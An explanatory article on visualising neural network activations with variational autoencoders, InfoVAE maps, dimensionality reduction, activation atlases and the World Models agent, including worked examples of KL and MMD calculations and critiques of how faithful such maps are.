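# Visualising hidden representations with variational autoencoder bottlenecks and generative models

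## Hidden representations, bottlenecks and generative models

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results and passes the new list on. The list that an internal layer computes for a given input is called an activation, or hidden representation. The network's intermediate results are all in its activations, so researchers study them to learn how it produces its outputs.

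Visualising hidden representations means turning these lists into something a person can view or read. One way is to pass an activation through a bottleneck, a layer or code with much less capacity than its input, and look at what comes out. Another is to train a generative model, which produces new data resembling its training examples, to turn the activation into a picture or text. Researchers often combine the two. The studied network is the one whose activations they inspect, as distinct from the second model they use to inspect it.

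### Why activations are hard to read

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the company's language model Claude takes in words and produces words, but in between works with long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls such lists "opaque to a human reader" even though they hold rich information about the computation.

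Part of the difficulty is the amount of data. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for drawing such data, gives an example in which a language model represents each of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia with 768 numbers, or about 373 million numbers for a fairly small encyclopedia.

Activations are also hard to read because their numbers usually have no fixed place on a grid. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit is a list of several hundred numbers too, but anyone can read it because each number has a set position. In a fully connected layer, one could shuffle the order of the numbers, shuffle the weights on either side to match, and the network would compute the same thing. Individual numbers also don't usually stand for single things. One number might rise for dogs, grass and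 a certain kind of evening light, because training adjusts the weights until the output is right and doesn't require any number to match a concept that people have a word for.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together to copy their input through a restricted code. The encoder computes a code z from the input x, and the decoder computes a reconstruction x′ from z:

z = f(x),  x′ = g(z)

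The code z is called the latent code, and the space of all possible codes is the latent space. Training reduces the difference between x and x′, often measured as the squared error summed over all the numbers. If z had as many numbers as x, the encoder and decoder could just copy the input. When z has fewer, the encoder can keep only part of the input, and training favours the part that helps most in rebuilding the rest. A narrower code compresses more and can lose more, as *Dynamic Narrowing of VAE Bottlenecks Using GECO and L0 Regularization* (2020) notes. To inspect a network, x can be either an image or an activation recorded from that network.

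A bottleneck can limit information without using a short list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder has a wide code, often wider than the activation, but only a few entries can be active at once. Each entry stands for a direction in activation space, which people label afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this with a natural language autoencoder, in which an English description replaces the code. Its capacity is limited by how much information a short text can carry.

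*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that a plain autoencoder's latent space has no structure, so a randomly chosen code usually decodes to something meaningless. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the latent space as a map. The training objective only measures how well each training example is reconstructed, so it doesn't constrain the regions between the examples or which examples end up next to each other.

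### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds the missing structure by making the code noisy. For each input, the encoder outputs two numbers per latent unit, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over codes. The code itself is a random draw from that distribution:

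z = μ + σε

where ε is a fresh random number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder then rebuilds the input from z. Writing the draw in this form keeps the randomness in ε, separate from anything the network has to learn, so gradient descent can adjust μ and σ straight through the sampling step. In a later tutorial, Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe the encoder and decoder as two coupled models, the first being an approximate inverse of the second.

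The training loss has two terms:

loss = reconstruction error + KL(encoder's distribution ‖ prior)

The prior is a fixed distribution over codes, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every unit. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are the same. The negative of the loss is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the data, so reducing the loss raises that bound.

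For Gaussians the KL term has an exact formula, which Kingma and Welling derive in an appendix. For one latent unit and one input it is

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

Suppose the encoder gives a unit a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then μ² is 4, σ² is 0.25 and ln σ² is about −1.386, so the KL divergence is ½ (4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 2.32 nats. A nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm, equal to about 1.44 bits. Moving the mean away from zero contributes 2 nats, and making the distribution narrower than the prior contributes the remaining 0.32.

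If the encoder outputs mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for a unit, the KL is ½ (0 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 0. If it outputs these values for every input, the unit carries no information, because the decoder receives only noise unrelated to the input. To carry information, a unit has to shift its mean from one input to another or reduce its noise, and either change raises the KL.

But a unit can have a positive KL term and still carry no information about the input. This would happen if the encoder gave mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 for every input, which makes the KL term 2.32 nats. According to *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), the KL term averaged over the data equals the information that the code holds about the input plus the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. In this example, all 2.32 nats are mismatch. Because the mismatch is never negative, the average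 KL is an upper limit on the information that the code holds about the input.

The noise also makes a VAE's latent space worth looking at. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) explains that pressure from the KL term makes the distributions for different inputs spread out and overlap, so a code drawn for one input may be more likely under another input's distribution. The decoder will then sometimes confuse the two inputs. This confusion adds least to the reconstruction error when the inputs are similar, so training tends to place similar inputs close together. With only two latent units, this arrangement can be drawn as a map on a page. Kingma and Welling drew such maps for handwritten digits and for photographs of a face by decoding a regular grid of codes.

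When several inputs share a region of a VAE's latent space and the error measure is squared error, the decoder's best output there is their average. Lai and colleagues give this as the fundamental reason why VAEs produce blurry images. When a VAE reconstructs activations, their average may be a state that the studied network never enters, and nobody will spot this by eye as they would a blurry picture.

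A second, opposite failure is called posterior collapse. If the decoder is powerful enough to produce convincing data without the code z, training can end with every latent unit at mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the decoder ignoring z. The outputs may look fine, but they no longer depend on the input.

### What beta trades off

Burgess and colleagues study a variant in which a number called beta multiplies the KL term:

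loss = reconstruction error + β × KL

At β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. A larger β penalises information more heavily, which narrows the bottleneck without removing any units. Separate units then usually follow separate properties of the data, but the reconstruction is less accurate. Both effects come from the split of the KL term into information and mismatch. Penalising mismatch more heavily pushes the codes towards the prior, whose units are independent of each other, and penalising information more heavily reduces what the code can hold about the input.

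A small experiment by Burgess and colleagues gives an idea of the size of the effect. Their images showed a blurred dot on a black background, and only its horizontal and vertical position varied. An ordinary VAE spread these two facts over four latent units, while a VAE with β = 150 used two. In the ordinary VAE's latent space, a small step usually moved the dot a little, but at certain boundaries the dot jumped, and reconstructions near those boundaries sometimes had two dots. So the tendency to place similar things together is only a tendency, and a map from a weakly constrained VAE can have tears in it. (The value 150 is not a useful guide for other settings. How strongly a given beta acts depends on how the reconstruction error is scaled.)

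Another of their experiments shows which factors a low-capacity code leaves out. The data were white shapes that varied in position, size, shape and rotation. A simplified model received these true factors directly and passed them to a decoder through noisy channels. The permitted KL rose from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. At 3.1 nats the reconstructions showed only the object's position. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8.

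The order follows from the error measure, because drawing a shape a few pixels from its true place produces more pixel error than drawing it at the wrong angle. Similarly, when the input is an activation, a small code trained on squared error keeps the directions in which activations vary most. The loss contains no term for whether the studied network relies on those directions.

### Diffusion models

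A diffusion model generates data by removing noise in many small steps. For training, a fixed process adds Gaussian noise to a real example until almost nothing of the example remains. At any stage, the noisy version is a·x + √(1 − a²)·ε, where x is the clean example, ε is random noise and a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A neural network learns to reverse this process one step at a time by estimating the clean example from the noisy one. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise and applies the learned step repeatedly. Lai and colleagues describe this as a relative of the VAE with a fixed encoder and a learned decoder, and note that each denoising step is easier than producing a complete sample at once. However, generation is slow because each sample takes many passes through the network. Current generators of images, audio and video use this method, according to *Memorization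 and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026). A diffusion model can also take a condition, an extra input that guides what it produces. If the condition is an activation, the model can be used to visualise that activation.

### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Researchers were plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions long before VAEs existed, and three methods that don't rely on an autoencoder are widely used today. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the data onto the few perpendicular axes that preserve the most variance. t-SNE keeps points that are close neighbours in the original space close together in the plot, but doesn't preserve larger distances well. UMAP is similar to t-SNE, but pulls neighbours together more strongly, which produces more compact clusters.

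A two-dimensional picture keeps much more of the variance in some datasets than in others. In the Wikipedia example, de Bodt and colleagues found that the first two principal components held under 7% of the variance, and the PCA picture showed little useful structure. t-SNE and UMAP both separated recognisable topics such as mathematics and video games. For measurements of mouse brain cells, the first two components held 49%. The reviewers recommend treating all such pictures as a source of hypotheses to test by other means, which seems right for maps of activations too.

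In their standard forms, t-SNE and UMAP arrange one fixed set of points, and adding a new point afterwards is awkward. A trained encoder is a function, so it can place new inputs on the map. A decoder does the reverse, generating an activation or image for any spot on the map, even an empty one. PCA can also do both, but its mappings are linear.

### A bottleneck inside the network or added to it

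Some studied networks already have a bottleneck by design, a narrow layer whose output, the code, feeds the later layers. Those layers can't use information missing from the code unless it reaches them by another route, such as a connection that skips the narrow layer. In such a network the code is part of the computation, but it is still unclear whether a person can interpret it correctly.

In other cases the studied network has no narrow layer, so researchers train a second model on its recorded activations. *Coloring the Black Box* (2019) does this by fitting a VAE to the hidden activations of a classifier. The classifier never uses the VAE's code, so a pattern on the map could reflect the classifier or the VAE's own loss, prior or number of units. An added bottleneck is appealing because it can be fitted to almost any network that is already trained, but using it as evidence about how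 that network works requires an extra argument.

### Three uses of a generative model

Researchers in this field use generative models for quite different purposes, and evidence that a model works well for one purpose doesn't show that it works well for the others.

When a model is used to map activations, the encoder is the interesting part. It gives each activation a position among the others, and the reader looks for groups, paths and outliers. The decoder is there mostly to make training possible.

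A generative model can turn an activation into a corresponding picture, game screen or paragraph, which is useful for seeing what one particular state contains. This can also introduce errors, because a good generator has learned what pictures or paragraphs normally look like and fills in details the activation lacks. If the activation records that there is a dog but not its colour, the generator must still give the dog a colour. Drawing several samples from the same activation helps identify these additions, since details that vary between samples probably come from the generator, while those that stay constant probably come from the activation.

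Finally, a generative model can learn the distribution of the activations themselves, without producing anything for a person to look at. It can then be used to judge which activations are normal for the studied network. This is useful for steering, in which researchers change a network's output by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. Adding a large vector can produce activations that never occur in the network on its own, and the generative model can help detect or correct them.

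### Readable is not the same as faithful

The simplest way to check whether a code keeps enough information is to measure how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Always predicting the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

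A code can have a high FVE and still lose information the network needs. Imagine a digit classifier with a layer that varies mostly with the thickness of the pen stroke and only slightly with the difference between a 4 and a 9. A code that kept the thickness and dropped the difference would have a high FVE, but the classifier could no longer tell the two digits apart. Conversely, a low FVE can be harmless if the later layers don't use most of the variation.

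In the substitution test, researchers run the studied network on an input up to the chosen layer, replace the activation with its reconstruction, and run the remaining layers. They compare the output with the normal one over many inputs, for instance by measuring how often a classifier still gives the same label. A useful baseline is to substitute the mean activation, which shows how badly the network does when that layer carries no information about the particular input. If behaviour barely changes under the reconstruction, the code and decoder together have kept what the later layers need, at least for the kinds of input tested.

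Passing the test does not show that a person can read the code correctly, and this is clearest when the code is text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that their reconstruction objective does not require the text to be readable, or even to be about the content of the activation. In principle, the two halves of the system could use word order or punctuation to encode the activation and rebuild it very well, while the sentences mislead anyone who takes them at face value. In practice, the team found that a suitable starting point and a penalty for drifting from it kept the text readable, though some of its claims were still false. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a particular king whom the passage never mentions.

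Pictures raise the same difficulty, and a picture that can't be converted back into an activation doesn't even allow a substitution test. If the studied network takes images as input, researchers can feed it the picture and check whether it produces a similar activation. A match still wouldn't show which features of the picture were responsible. To test a particular interpretation, researchers have to change the feature they believe the activation represents, convert the change back into an activation, and check whether the network's behaviour changes as the interpretation predicts.

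## A two-dimensional map of an image classifier's activations

*Coloring the Black Box*, by Arturo Pardo and four colleagues, uses an added bottleneck of two units to map the activations inside two image classifiers. The main one sorts images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into ten classes. It has 12 hidden layers of 200 units each and correctly classifies 96.57% of the test digits.

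For each image of a digit, Pardo and colleagues recorded the activations of all 12 layers and joined them into a vector of 2,400 numbers. An encoder reduces this vector to two numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the 2,400 from them. The two numbers are the coordinates of a dot on the map, so each image's position summarises its activations across the hidden layers.

The other classifier takes images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, also in ten classes. Most of its layers are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The team left these layers for later work and recorded only the three fully connected layers near the output, which have 512 units each. The CIFAR-10 map therefore covers only the end of the computation, after earlier layers have done much to separate the classes. The classifier labels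 76.2% of test images correctly, which the team puts at about 10% below the state of the art.

### How InfoVAE arranges the codes

The autoencoder is an InfoVAE, a variant of the VAE that Zhao, Song and Ermon introduced in *InfoVAE* (2017). An ordinary VAE's KL term penalises the information in the codes and their overall mismatch with the prior equally, although a map needs the information. InfoVAE gives the two parts separate weights:

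loss = reconstruction error + (1 − α) × information + λ × mismatch

Setting α = 0 and λ = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. With α = 1, the loss does not penalise the information that codes carry about their inputs, and training pushes the codes towards the prior only as a group.

*Dimensionality Reduction of SDSS Spectra with Variational Autoencoders* (2020), which applies InfoVAE to astronomical data, notes that the mismatch would be expensive to calculate as a KL divergence, because the overall distribution of codes blends a separate Gaussian for every input. InfoVAE can replace it with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs only samples. It compares the codes from a small batch of inputs with random points from the prior. A function k scores how close two points are, typically from 1 for identical points down to almost 0 for distant ones, and

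MMD = average k(prior, prior) − 2 × average k(code, prior) + average k(code, code)

where each average runs over pairs of points. If the codes have the same distribution as the prior, all three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. Suppose instead that every code sits at the centre of a two-dimensional map, and that k is exp(−d²/2) for points a distance d apart. The averages are then 1/3 for two prior points, 1/2 for a code and a prior point, and 1 for two codes. The MMD is 1/3 − 1 + 1 = 1/3, and training can lower it by spreading the codes out.

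Zhao and colleagues trained models with two latent units on 500 MNIST digits. Errors over hundreds of pixels easily outweigh a mismatch in two units, so they set λ to 1,000. The InfoVAE's codes matched the prior almost exactly, while an ordinary VAE's matched it very poorly. In another test, with a very flexible decoder, the ordinary VAE suffered posterior collapse, which InfoVAE avoided, and a classifier trained on the ordinary VAE's codes did no better than guessing. But when the code had few units, a plain autoencoder with no constraint on its codes preserved digit identity even better than InfoVAE. Forcing the codes into a round Gaussian cloud therefore loses some information about which digit is which, and the loss is greatest in a two-unit map.

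Pardo and colleagues describe an encoder that returns a single point for each activation vector, and a loss with only two terms, squared reconstruction error and MMD. If this description is complete, their model has no noise in its codes and is closer to a plain autoencoder with a regularised latent space than to the VAE of Kingma and Welling. This affects how to read the map, because the noise leads a VAE to put similar inputs close together. Without it, the loss doesn't encourage this, though similar activations will still often land close together because the encoder is continuous.

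The team also doesn't report how accurately the decoder rebuilds the 2,400 numbers, and they didn't run a substitution test. Two numbers can certainly encode a digit's class, but we don't know how much else of the classifier's computation they encode.

### Where the mistakes lie

In the first experiment, Pardo and colleagues saved the classifier's activations throughout 30 cycles of training and fitted one autoencoder to all of them. Using a single autoencoder puts early and late activations on the same map. Each image traces a line as training goes on, and the lines for different digits move apart.

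They then fitted a new autoencoder to the activations of the finished classifier. The digits formed clusters by class, and most of the misclassified ones in both the training and test sets lay between clusters. A 4 labelled as a 2 had weak activations and lay between the clusters for 4 and 2. A 6 with a small loop, labelled as a 4, activated units associated with both digits and lay about halfway between their clusters.

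A flat map can't show all the similarities between digits in the classifier's activations. Ten digits make 45 pairs, but if each digit occupies one connected region, at most 24 of those pairs can share a border. An image intermediate between two digits whose regions don't touch can't sit on a border between them, and may land in a third digit's region instead.

Which digits end up as neighbours may also depend on the run. The prior is round, so rotating the whole map leaves the MMD unchanged, and the encoder and decoder can adjust to any orientation. Rotation would be harmless, but a change in neighbours would alter which mistakes appear to lie "between" which classes. The team didn't test for this by fitting several autoencoders to the same activations, or compare maps of several classifiers trained from different starting weights.

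### Predicting errors from a position

A second small network, the estimator, takes the two map coordinates and predicts how wrong the classifier is. The error it has to predict is

e = ½ × the sum over the ten outputs of (target − output)²

where the target is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If the output for the right class is 0.9 and the rest are 0, e is 0.005. For a misclassified image, e is always at least 0.25, because some wrong class must have an output at least as high as the right one, and the lowest error under that condition occurs when both are 0.5. The estimator learns the base-10 logarithm of e. The classifier's training is unaffected, since no gradients flow back to it from the autoencoder or the estimator.

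The estimator worked fairly well on the MNIST test set, where the predicted error was on average two to three orders of magnitude higher for misclassified digits than for correctly classified ones. Pardo and colleagues suggest using such estimates to discard unclear classifications or to weight each classifier's vote when combining several.

The estimator was much less reliable on CIFAR-10. Many cats and dogs lay inside each other's clusters, where it predicts a low error. For classes that the classifier often gets wrong, such as cats, dogs and birds, the team reports estimates of roughly 0.001 to 0.01. An estimate of 0.01 for a misclassified image is at least 25 times too low.

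Part of this failure comes from training on logarithms. Suppose a spot on the map has 100 images, of which 90 are classified correctly with an error of 0.001 and ten are misclassified with an error of 0.5. The average error there is about 0.051, but the average logarithm is about −2.73, which corresponds to an error of 0.0019. An estimator that learns the average logarithm therefore underestimates the average error by a factor of more than 25. Training on the plain error would fix that, but the estimator still couldn't pick out the ten bad images, because it gives all images at the same spot the same estimate.

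The cats and dogs may be misplaced because the classifier's activations for a dog it mistakes for a cat are just like those for a real cat, in which case no method that uses only these layers could detect the mistake. Or the 1,536 recorded numbers may contain signs of the mistake that the two-number code drops. Training an estimator on the full activations would help show which explanation is right, but the team didn't try this. They also didn't compare their estimates with the simplest alternative, the size of the classifier's own largest output, which already serves as a rough measure of confidence. They call the CIFAR-10 result "in many ways a positive result" because the estimates were higher for classes on which the classifier does badly. That could help someone decide which classes need more training data, but it doesn't make the estimates reliable for flagging mistakes in individual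 images.

### Sorting the units by class

Pardo and colleagues also used the decoder to work out which of the 2,400 units respond to which digit. For each digit, they estimated how its codes are distributed on the map, then calculated the average position and decoded it. This gave an approximate typical activation for every unit. They then assigned each unit to the digit for which its typical activation was highest and reordered each layer so that units for the same digit were side by side.

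In the reordered network, about the same number of units belong to each digit. Images of a given digit activate a column of units that runs through the layers towards the output. Some other units have negative activations for that digit, but more stay near zero. A misclassified image tends to produce a weak column or two columns.

The team justifies using the map by the difficulty of integrating over 2,400 dimensions. But a typical activation is an average, which can be computed directly from the recorded activations of all the 3s, for example. This takes little computation and is more accurate than decoding an average position. The grouping of units by the digit that activates them most also makes the bright columns less surprising, since the group for 3 will then light up, on average, for 3s. An untrained network might show a fainter version of the same pattern, and a comparison with one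 would have shown how much training contributed.

### Noisy and altered images

To test the effect of noise, Pardo and colleagues made 200 copies of one handwritten 1 from the test set and added different random noise to each. As they raised the noise from a standard deviation of 0 to 0.3, the copies' dots scattered away from the original on the map, and the classifier began to label some copies as 2s and 4s. They then trained the same architecture on images with noise of varying strength, up to a standard deviation of 1. On that network's own map, the copies stayed much closer together, and the network made fewer serious errors. The test illustrates well what training with noise can do, but it follows only one digit.

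They also used the map to follow adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image meant to make a classifier mislabel it. The method adjusts the pixels over 100 steps, each time in the direction that brings the output closer to a chosen wrong class. For six CIFAR-10 images, they attempted an attack towards each of the ten classes and drew the path of the activations. In successful attacks, the activations moved from the cluster of the true class to that of the target, often along the same routes as in other attacks. A white car could be changed enough to be classified as a ship, a plane or a truck, but 100 steps weren't enough to get it classified as a bird, deer, dog or horse.

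Many paths crossed areas with a high predicted error, so the team suggests that an estimator could detect attacks at these crossings. But a defender usually receives only the finished image. If the attack has gone all the way into the target cluster, the estimator will predict a low error, as it does for the misplaced cats and dogs. An attack that stops near the border is easier to detect.

The same caution applies to using the map to find unusual activations in general. The encoder maps every input to some point, so an activation unlike any in its training data could land in the middle of a cluster, although Pardo and colleagues expect uncommon activations to land far from common ones.

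### Earlier maps made with t-SNE

Three years earlier, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, mapped hidden layers with t-SNE, using 2,000 test images at a time. They also found that errors gather where classes overlap. On CIFAR-10, with a convolutional network that was 78.7% accurate, most of the errors lay in a confused area at the centre of the map. When they put activations from several stages of training on one map, the early ones appeared in the middle. Since such different methods agree, both patterns are probably not by-products of InfoVAE.

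Rauber and colleagues also mapped networks before training, which *Coloring the Black Box* does not do. To measure how well a map separates the classes, they calculated the average share of each dot's six nearest neighbours that belonged to the same class. For MNIST digits, this was 89.12% for the raw pixels, 83.78% for the last hidden layer of an untrained network, and 98.36% for that layer after training. Most of the visible grouping on an MNIST map is therefore present before the network has learned anything, so neat clusters are weak evidence about training unless one knows how they looked at the start.

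Their most convincing result came from photographs of house numbers. Each digit formed two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and the other of light digits on dark backgrounds. (Decoding the average position of such a class, as in the sorting experiment, might produce an activation typical of neither kind.) This suggested that the networks were using capacity to represent a difference that doesn't matter for reading numbers. If so, removing the difference should improve accuracy. To test this, the team converted the images to outlines, which look the same in both cases, and trained the same architectures again. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for a fully connected network, or 1,030 more test images classified correctly, and by 0.65 points for a convolutional one. The double clusters also disappeared.

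Rauber and colleagues mapped units as well as images, placing two units close together if their activations rose and fell together or in opposition. The units most useful for recognising an 8 were scattered over this map before training and next to each other afterwards. This is better evidence that units specialise than the reordered columns are, because the positions don't depend on class labels and can be compared before and after training.

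They warn that t-SNE can produce misleading arrangements, and that some of the outliers on their maps might disappear with a different random start. An autoencoder can place new points on a finished map, but this is a smaller advantage over t-SNE than it was in 2019. *UnProjection* (Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues, 2021) describes how a neural network can learn to imitate an existing projection and then place new points on it. The paper's own method, NNInv, learns the reverse mapping, from any position on a finished map, including one made with t-SNE, back to high-dimensional data. One can therefore choose a projection for the quality of its map and add an encoder and decoder afterwards. An autoencoder trains both together, but it arranges its map primarily to reconstruct the data.

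### Pictures in place of dots

A dot on any of these maps means little until someone colours it by class or looks up the image behind it. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues replaced the dots with pictures. They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, an image classifier, and took the activation at one random position in each. They arranged these activations with UMAP, laid a grid over the result and averaged the activations in each cell. For each average, they used optimisation to create an image that produces a similar activation. The result is a sheet of small synthetic pictures that gradually change from fur to paws, ground, and then beaches and water.

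The atlas works on convolutional layers, which *Coloring the Black Box* leaves out. Such a layer has a separate activation vector for each position in the image, and joining them would give a very long vector. The atlas avoids this by treating each position as its own data point. As a result, it has no single dot for a whole image and can't show an image lying between two classes.

The map led to a causal test. In a comparison of the classes "grey whale" and "great white shark", the pictures on the shark side included something like the red stitching on a baseball, apparently because the same units respond to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. The team pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the classifier's top answer changed to great white shark. They tried ten such patches, for various pairs of classes, on 1,000 images each. A patch changed the answer to the intended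 class in about two out of five images, and in about half when they could choose the best corner and size. They also tested patches of random noise to check that the effect didn't come just from covering part of the image. The team acknowledges that patches designed by an algorithm work far more reliably, but the baseball example shows that people can find a working patch by reading the map.

Carter and colleagues note that the layout is sensitive to UMAP's settings, that an unsuitable grid size can hide features in the averages, and that atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare. The pictures also show averaged activations, which the network itself may never produce.

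Similar maps are still in use, often with more modest aims. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) study a network that separates real changes in the night sky from faults in telescope images. On a UMAP map of its last hidden layer, errors and uncertain cases gather along the border between the two classes. To measure uncertainty, they run two networks many times with random units switched off and calculate how much the predictions vary, whereas Pardo and colleagues calculate it from map positions. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then colour the map with the result. Because their measure doesn't depend on map position, an image in the wrong place can still get a high uncertainty. They use the map to help find types of error and mislabelled examples, and measure performance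 separately.

### Maps of language models

Transformer language models have a natural sequence of activations to map, because each token's residual stream vector changes from layer to layer. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) trained an autoencoder without a prior to compress each vector into two numbers. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers, and recorded the last token of each text at two places per layer, which gives 64 vectors of 4,096 numbers per text. *Coloring the Black Box* would have combined these into one point, but Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each vector separately, so each text traces a path across the map, and the average path is a smooth curve.

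The curve's meaning is less clear. The same study found that activations grow steadily larger through the layers, so the variation that a two-number code captures across all 64 vectors could mostly reflect each vector's depth in the model. The curve would then show little about what the text says.

The team did intervene in the model, but with PCA instead of the autoencoder. They laid a grid of points over the plane of the first two principal components, converted each point back into a full activation and replaced the real one with it at various layers. In the lower layers, the activations tended to return towards their usual path after this change. This goes further than looking at a map, but it isn't quite a substitution test, because the inserted points came from a grid and were not reconstructions of the original activations. The experiment also followed later activations for one standard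 prompt instead of measuring the accuracy of the model's output over many texts.

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) uses PCA and UMAP to map activations in GPT-2 and Llama models. Several of the clearest patterns concern position in the text. GPT-2's representations of position form a helix, and the first token has unusually large activations. As with depth in Llama, a strong pattern on the map can reflect how the model organises its computation, while the meaning of the text may lie in directions the map leaves out.

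In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) used VAEs to measure the shape of language-model activation spaces rather than to display them. Steering usually moves an activation in a straight line, which can take it outside the region of real activations if they lie on a curved surface. To test for curvature, the team trained several VAEs on activations from texts about each of four topics, including power-seeking and self-awareness. For 500 random pairs of activations per topic, they found the shortest route between the two latent codes, measuring each small step by how much it changes the decoder's output. They then divided the route's length by the straight-line distance between the codes. The ratio was often well above 1 and differed between topics, so they concluded that the activation spaces are not flat.

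The ratio is hard to interpret, however, because the route's length is measured in the units of activation space and the straight line's in the units of latent space. Without a correction for scale, a decoder that stretched a flat latent space evenly by a factor of ten would give a ratio of 10 with no curvature. The method also lengthens routes through areas where the VAEs disagree, so some of the effect may come from the VAEs themselves. Steering experiments provide better evidence of curvature. The team's method for moving activations along curved paths outperformed straight-line steering on two small language models, though it finds the paths with a nonlinear form of PCA rather than the VAEs. The ratio measurements still matter to anyone reading a latent map, because equal distances on the map can correspond to very different changes in the activations.

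A bottleneck for a language model can also be a picture. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (2026) describes a system that converts a model's activations into pixel art, rebuilds the activations from the pixels, and runs the rest of the model on the rebuilt activations. Pardo and colleagues never tried substituting rebuilt activations for the originals. Part of the training pushes each picture to resemble a chosen image of the relevant concept, so that people can recognise it. The language model performed worse as this resemblance increased. Small changes to the pixels could also alter its predictions considerably while the picture looked almost the same, so some of the information the model uses is in details that a person would miss.

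## World Models: an agent that sees through a small code

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained agents, which are programs that choose actions, to play two simple video games. Everything an agent received from the screen first passed through a VAE, so decoding the VAE's code gives a picture of the visual information available to the agent. The system can't run without this code, whereas the image classifier that Pardo and colleagues mapped never used the two-number code they fitted to it.

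### How the agent works

One of the agent's three parts is a VAE, which compresses each game frame from 12,288 numbers (64 by 64 pixels in three colours) into a code z. The code has 32 numbers in a car-racing game and 64 in a game based on Doom.

A recurrent network carries a state h from one time step to the next and learns to predict the next code from h, the current code and the action. Because the games involve chance, it predicts a probability distribution, which is a mixture of five Gaussians. If a monster might fire or hold still, the mixture can have a peak at each outcome, whereas a single Gaussian would be centred somewhere between them. The VAE and the recurrent network together form the world model, a learned simulator of the game.

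The third part, the controller, chooses the action with one linear formula:

action = W [z, h] + b

In the racing game, h has 256 numbers, so the controller has 288 inputs. Its three outputs control steering, acceleration and braking, and a final function squashes them into the permitted range. The controller therefore has 867 parameters, compared with more than 4.3 million in the VAE.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts one after another. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions, trained the VAE on the frames, and then trained the recurrent network on the resulting codes. Finally, they evolved the controller's weights, testing 64 variants at a time on 16 games each and using the scores to choose the next batch. In the racing game, only this last stage used the score, so the VAE had no information about what mattered for driving.

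The recurrent state depends only on earlier codes and actions, so a screen detail that never enters any code can't affect the controller. A substitution test is unnecessary because the agent always runs on the code.

Ha and Schmidhuber describe decoded frames as showing the quality of "the information the agent actually sees", but the frames show only part of the controller's input. They are decoded from the code, which supplies 32 of the controller's 288 inputs in the racing game and 64 of 1,088 in Doom. The rest come from the recurrent network.

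### Driving with and without the recurrent state

The racing game generates a new track each time and rewards the agent for covering the track's tiles quickly. The game counts as solved when the agent averages at least 900 over 100 tracks. A controller that received only z scored 632 ± 251, wobbling along the road and missing sharp corners. With both z and h, the score rose to 906 ± 21, and Ha and Schmidhuber knew of no earlier solution that had reached 900. In a test on 1,024 tracks, the same agent averaged 900.46, just above the threshold.

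Some of the improvement could have come from the controller's size, since without h it has only 99 parameters. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore also gave the z-only controller a hidden layer of 40 units, which brought it to 1,443 parameters, more than the full version has. This larger controller scored 788 ± 141. So h contributes something that a bigger controller can't extract from the current frame, probably information about how the scene is changing.

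Decoded frames would look equally good for the agent that scored 788 and the one that scored 906, because both use the same VAE. To get a picture from the recurrent network, one can sample a code from its predicted distribution and decode it. Ha and Schmidhuber did this repeatedly, feeding each sampled code back into the network as if it came from a real frame, and the trained agent could drive through the resulting imaginary tracks.

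### Changing the code by hand

The online version of *World Models* lets readers load a screenshot, change the numbers in its code with sliders and watch the decoder redraw the frame. This is a quick way to find out what each number represents. It works because VAE training adds noise to the codes, so the decoder learns to handle codes close to the real ones.

A slider may still change several things at once, as in Burgess and colleagues' dot images, where four units jointly encoded two coordinates. A slider's effect can also vary from frame to frame because the decoder is nonlinear.

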